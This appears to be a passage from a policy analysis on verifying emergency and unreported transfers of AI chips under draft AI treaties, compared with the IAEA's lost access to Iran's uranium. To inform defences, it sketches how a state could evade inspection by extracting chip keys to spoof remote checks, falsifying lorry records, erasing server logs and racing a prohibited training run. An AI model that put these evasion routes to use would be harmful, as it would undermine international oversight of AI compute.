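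If the dam held and the engineers gave the all-clear at hour 20, about 540 servers would be out of the hall, and State A's notice of 1 March for the shipment to B-03 would no longer match what was in Hall 2. State A could bring the servers back or ask to send them to B-03 directly from R-2. The direct route would avoid another journey by road, but inspectors would have to do the pre-shipment tests at the warehouse. With enough power for five servers at a time and half an hour for each test, the tests would take 54 hours.

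## Verifying a transfer after it has happened

Suppose a storm had cut State A's communications during the dam alarm. Crews moved all 1,000 servers to R-2 without seals, trackers or a call to the monitoring body, and inspectors arrived five days after the last lorry left A-14. State A reports that the lorries drove straight to the warehouse and that nobody has switched on a server since. The inspectors must decide whether that is true.

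The drafts give little guidance on verifying a transfer after it has happened. The September text on If Anyone Builds It does not define the "post-facto verification" it requires. Under the November text by Scher and colleagues, the check covers only whether the transfer "occurred as reported", so a vague report is easy to confirm. If State A reported only that 1,000 servers went to R-2, counting the servers there would be enough to confirm it. The report should therefore also give the route, each lorry's arrival time and a statement that the chips stayed switched off. Neither draft sets a deadline for the check or explicitly states a right to enter the new site.

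### What inspectors can still find out

Inspectors can use the same electronic tests as for an observed transfer to show that all 8,000 registered H100s are in the warehouse and working. A five-day delay barely weakens this finding. It does much more damage to the inspectors' continuity of knowledge, meaning their unbroken assurance about where the chips were and whether anyone used or altered them. Inspectors can redo the count after the delay, but the chips carry no reliable record of where they have been.

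| Question | Best evidence | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the chips here? | Count and timed test run | Strong |
| Are they the right ones? | Signed challenge, labels, earlier photographs | Strong, unless someone has extracted the keys |
| Is the count complete? | Last register, repair reports, a search of Hall 2 | Strong if the register was accurate |
| Where were they in between? | Lorry records, road cameras, drivers' accounts | Moderate, because State A holds most of the records |
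| Did anyone run them? | Electricity meters, fuel deliveries, server logs | Moderate at R-2, weak elsewhere |
| Did anyone alter them? | Opening and X-raying a sample | Weak |

Tampering with chips during a transfer could cause problems long afterward. If State A's technicians extracted the secret keys from 40 chips at a stop along the way, they could return the chips and later use the keys to make a cheap computer answer remote checks in the chips' place. After any gap in observation, inspectors should therefore stop relying on remote answers from those chips and check them in person.

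### The inspection at R-2

The inspectors could work through the case as follows.

1. **Secure the site.** They seal the doors, set up cameras, search departing vehicles and read the electricity meter.
2. **Take an inventory.** They count the servers, scan every label and start the electronic tests. R-2 can power only five servers at a time, so testing all 1,000 takes 100 hours, but a random sample of 57 takes six.
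3. **Match the identities.** They compare the results with the last register and the repair reports, while colleagues search Hall 2 for anything left behind.
4. **Look for tampering.** With no seals to examine, they check lids and screws for fresh tool marks and compare some circuit boards with earlier photographs.
5. **Check the records.** They compare lorry, power and network data with State A's timeline.
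6. **Interview the staff.** They speak to drivers and technicians separately, before anyone has had much time to agree on a story.
7. **Close or escalate the case.** They report what they confirmed and, separately, what they could not.

Power records are the most useful evidence of whether the chips ran. Running all 1,000 servers for 35 hours at 10 kilowatts each would use about 350 megawatt-hours. R-2's 50-kilowatt connection could have supplied at most 6 megawatt-hours in five days. Generators could have supplied the rest, but they would have burned roughly 95,000 litres of diesel, about three road tankers' worth. The same computation would use about as much energy however many H100s it ran on, because fewer chips would have to run for longer.

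R-2's meter would not show that the servers had spent three days in a hall somewhere else, so inspectors would have to check records of the journey for the missing time. The drive takes about an hour and a half, and in many countries lorries carry a tachograph, which records speed and driving time. State A could falsify 13 tachographs, but it would also have to deal with the toll cameras, the drivers and their phones.

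Server logs are weaker evidence because the owner can erase them. A small management computer in each server keeps the log, which records start-ups and temperatures. A few blank logs might mean nothing, but 1,000 logs that all began on 12 March would be a good reason to keep the case open.

### How long inspectors can wait

The formula for reaching the Strict Threshold also gives the most computation that could have taken place in a gap:

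share of the Strict Threshold = N × (G − R) ÷ 11,700

N is the number of H100-equivalents, G is the length of the gap in days, and R is how many of those days a cheat would need for driving, installing the chips and removing them again.

Crews could empty Hall 2 in 33 hours. If installing the servers in a secret hall and removing them again each took 33 hours, and driving took three hours, R would be 69 hours. That would leave 51 hours of the five days for computing, enough for nearly one and a half prohibited runs. If inspectors had arrived within four days, they could have ruled out a complete run on these assumptions.

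A cheat who didn't plan to return the chips could skip the removal and finish in about 70 hours. Installing servers as each lorry arrived would save more time. Most real installations take much longer. NVIDIA said in 2024 that xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips, began training 19 days after its first rack arrived, and presented this as extraordinarily fast. But a state that had planned a diversion could prepare the cables and rehearse, so a treaty should not rely on installation taking weeks.

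Installation also adds little to the time inspectors have when fewer chips are missing. At the same pace, crews could install 50 servers in under two hours, while the 400 chips in them would need 29 days to reach the threshold.

The November draft also prohibits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations. The ban covers models trained before the treaty, many of which anyone can download. The limit is a tenth of the Strict Threshold, so 8,000 chips could exceed it in only three and a half hours.

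| H100-equivalents out of sight | Installation | Time to the post-training limit | Time to the Strict Threshold | Suggested deadline for inspectors to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 33 hours | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 24 hours |
| 2,000 | 8 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 3 days |
| 400 | 2 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 2 weeks |
| 40 | Minutes | 29 days | 292 days | 90 days |

The two training times start once the chips are running. The suggested deadlines are at most about half the time a cheat would need to install the chips and reach the Strict Threshold, so that inspectors who find chips missing still have time to search for them. No practical deadline would protect the post-training limit in a large evacuation, so in that case the treaty has to depend on the seals, cameras and low-powered refuge that make it hard to run the chips at all.

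Scher and colleagues already scale their deadlines for registering existing clusters to cluster size. Clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents must be registered by day 1, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could reach the Strict Threshold. The principle is sensible, but the schedule leaves less than two days to find a cluster of 1,000 that misses its deadline.

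Short gaps can also add up, because developers can save a half-trained model and continue later. Suppose 400 chips went out of sight ten times in a year, for three days each time. Each gap would allow at most about a tenth of a prohibited run, but together they come to 12,000 chip-days, just over the 11,700 needed for a full run. The monitoring body should keep a running total of unobserved chip-days for each Party and shorten its deadlines as the total grows.

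### Iran's missing uranium

The IAEA has been trying since June 2025 to check a stockpile that Iran may have moved in an emergency. The stockpile included more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for nine or ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified the stockpile a few days before the war began, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* (2025).

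On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, the same day that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said he had replied that day that Iran must declare any transfer from a safeguarded facility to another place in the country. He had also offered to work with Iran on the measures.

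The United States bombed the Isfahan site and the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz on 22 June. Some strikes appeared to have hit the entrances to tunnels where Iran stored enriched material. Inspectors stayed in Iran throughout the 12-day war and were ready to return to the sites, but Iran did not let them.

In September, Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran then let inspectors into many of the undamaged facilities, but it still sent no report on the damaged ones or the material in them. Grossi told the board in November that verification was "long overdue" (IAEA, 2025). The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but it had been without access for five months.

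A year later, little had improved. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency said it still didn't know the new plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the preceding quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a joint complaint by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half.

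Outsiders infer much of what they say about the uranium's whereabouts from satellite images. The Jerusalem Post, citing an Associated Press interview with Grossi, describes an image of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into the Isfahan site on 9 June 2025. Analysts believe the containers held highly enriched uranium and have probably not moved since. Grossi called the agency's view "our best estimate" because inspectors had not been able to check the material or its seals.

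| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had more than 400 kg of 60 percent uranium shortly before the war | Inspection | Known |
| A truck took 18 containers into the Isfahan site on 9 June | Satellite image | Known |
| The containers held highly enriched uranium | Interpretation of the image | Inferred |
| Most of the stockpile is still at Isfahan | Images and earlier records | Inferred |
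| Iran moved uranium under its "special measures" | No declaration or inspection | Unknown |

The truck arrived four days before Araghchi's letter, so the image is not evidence that Iran carried out the measures he announced. Grossi still thought in July 2026 that the stockpiles were at the nuclear sites, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Grossi may well be right, but inspectors have not confirmed it.

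Satellite images were similarly limited at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified complex. In September 2026, Grossi said that satellites had detected movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside (Ynetnews, *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026).

The storage site may also be getting harder to inspect. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the approaches to the uranium. CNN's sources in American intelligence thought this could help Iran claim that it couldn't reach the material. In November, the four Western governments said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged facilities, and attributed this view to Grossi. The United States is not a neutral judge, since it had bombed those facilities,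 but Iran has a strong motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips would pose much the same political problem. Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to declare transfers, but the IAEA could not force it to disclose a location or grant access. Refuge sites declared in advance would at least give chip inspectors somewhere to start. Under a treaty, a facility should also not count as declared until the monitoring body has its address and has visited it.

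Chips are easier to count than uranium because each chip remains a single item with its own identity. Inspectors have to weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a state can split it, blend it or convert it to another chemical form.

Chips are harder to search for than enriched uranium in one respect, because they emit no radiation. Shielded uranium is also difficult to detect, but handling it can leave particles on walls and equipment that inspectors can swab and identify years later. A hall that once held 8,000 H100s would contain empty racks, heavy cables and perhaps a large cooling system, all of which have innocent uses.

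Uranium hidden for 20 years is still usable, but AI chips have a short life, so a state that hides them has a reason to use them immediately. From 13 June 2025 to 19 November 2026, 8,000 hidden H100s running at the drafters' assumed speed could have completed about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. That is 360 times the Strict Threshold and about 70 percent of the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

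Recovering chips also achieves less than recovering uranium. If inspectors find all of Iran's uranium and none has gone into a weapon, the danger from that stockpile is largely under control. But a model trained in a prohibited run may already be on a hard drive in another city by the time inspectors find all the chips. Inspecting in the first few days therefore matters more for chips.

### When the count is short

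Registers can be up to 90 days old, so inspectors first have to work out how many chips should be present. Suppose that State A had left five servers in Hall 2, and that inspectors then found fewer chips at R-2 than they expected. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| On the register of 15 January | 8,000 |
| Sent away for repair since then | −60 |
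| Replacements received | +52 |
| **Expected in total** | **7,992** |
| Found at R-2 | 7,928 |
| Found in Hall 2 | 40 |
| **Missing** | **24** |

Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent difference "material unaccounted for", and they allow for measurement error. Chips can be counted exactly, so the difference should be zero. The 24 missing chips, or three servers' worth, are enough for an undeclared covered cluster. However, they would take 16 months to reach the Strict Threshold, so the monitoring body has time to search for them properly.

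Inspectors can use the serial numbers to work out where to look for the chips, which might be at a repair workshop that forgot to report them or on another site's register because of a clerical error. If the same serial number appears on two registers, at least one register is wrong. If inspectors found 16 extra H100s at R-2 that no register listed, State A would have to explain where they had been before the flood.

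While the case is open, the chips at R-2 should stay off, as Article VII of the November draft requires whenever the monitoring body can't get enough assurance about how hardware is used. Keeping them off would cost an honest owner up to $228,000 a day for the whole shipment, which gives State A a strong reason to find its missing records.

### When a Party refuses an inspection

If State A kept inspectors out of R-2, another government could raise the matter under Article XI. The November text gives State A 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the 8,000 chips were already running, they could finish a prohibited run before the acknowledgement was due. According to the notes in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters chose five days, half the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten, because AI moves quickly, and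 even five may be too long. For missing chips, 24 hours would be a better limit.

A government or the monitoring body can also seek a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the request. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, but this helps only if some officials are already nearby. In 24 hours, 8,000 running chips could complete two-thirds of a prohibited run, or crews could load about 720 servers onto lorries.

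The two drafts differ most on who can authorise the visit. The September draft, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires a majority of the 15-member Executive Council. The November draft requires consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared political retaliation or a visit that found nothing.

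Both MIRI drafts also require the inspected Party to approve the inspectors. If State A could keep rejecting inspectors, it could defeat the 24-hour rule. The monitoring body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, and the treaty should make approval permanent once an inspector is listed. Each Party faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year. That is plenty for checking a few suspicious warehouses, but a search for three missing servers could use them all.

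If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the Party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing and destroying chips by military force. The notes to the September draft suggest that the Council could also take a case to the United Nations, where the five permanent members of the Security Council would have a veto.

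The November draft has a serious flaw here. It describes force as a last resort, to be preceded by measures such as sanctions except in an emergency, yet it would let one government decide on an air strike when approving an inspection takes two. Every proactive Council decision needs consensus, so either China or the United States could block a finding against itself. But under Article XII, a single government may take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence. The Council reviews the action only afterwards.

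This arrangement could make disputes over a few missing lorries very dangerous. It could also destroy the evidence needed to settle them. The IAEA lost access to Iran's main enrichment sites when the bombing started. For emergency transfers, the treaty should let the monitoring body inspect the reported destination automatically, without a Council vote. It should also require any government considering force to demand an inspection first, unless waiting would clearly allow a dangerous run to finish.

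### Moves that nobody reported

A state or company that wants to hide chips will not file an emergency notice. Inspectors would have to discover the move from its traces, using many of the same methods. They could not rely on the register alone, because a dishonest operator can keep listing chips it has moved.

At a declared facility, the simplest method is a daily electronic roll-call in which every chip responds to a signed challenge. Continuous verification under Article VII would provide the legal basis. If 8,000 chips left a site overnight, the monitoring body would know the next morning. Electricity use provides a rough second check. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts before cooling, so removing 1,000 servers would cut its consumption by 8 percent. Removing five would cut it by 0.04 percent, too small a change to notice.

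An operator could claim that a few chips missing from the roll-call had failed. At a failure rate of 1 to 9 percent a year, between 3 and 25 chips would fail each day at a site of that size. The site should therefore keep every failed chip in a locked room until it appears in a repair report, and inspectors should sometimes check that the room's contents match the list of failed chips.

Once chips have reached an undeclared building, the number of them determines which methods are likely to find them. Scher and colleagues rated the usefulness of various methods for governments checking on one another:

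| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | High | High | High | High |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High |
| Monitoring of the black market | High | High | High | High |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and other human sources | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Satellites and aircraft | High | Some | None | None |
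| Electricity use | High | None | None | None |

These ratings are the drafters' untested judgements, and some look generous. Sales records can show who bought a chip but not where the buyer later moved it. Whistleblowing depends on somebody who knows about the chips coming forward. The drafters expect many to do so, because they think governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI was already widespread. Both drafts protect informants and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. Moving 1,000 servers would involve drivers, electricians and guards, any of whom might talk, but two loyal employees could move three servers in a van.

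Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the remaining verification. The drafts forbid Parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or to deliberately hide things from that monitoring. The November text requires a Party that discovers a prohibited training run to report it, but its articles on chips don't require a Party to report missing hardware. A government might keep quiet to protect a source, or accuse a rival on weak evidence. Inspectors should therefore treat a tip as a reason to visit a site, not as proof of a violation.

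Some unreported moves will be honest mistakes, such as a technician sending a rack to the wrong building. If every late notice risked sanctions, operators would be tempted to hide errors. A Party that reports a missed transfer before inspectors discover it should face only a full inventory and a period of closer monitoring, provided all the chips are present and the power records show no sign that anyone used them in the meantime.
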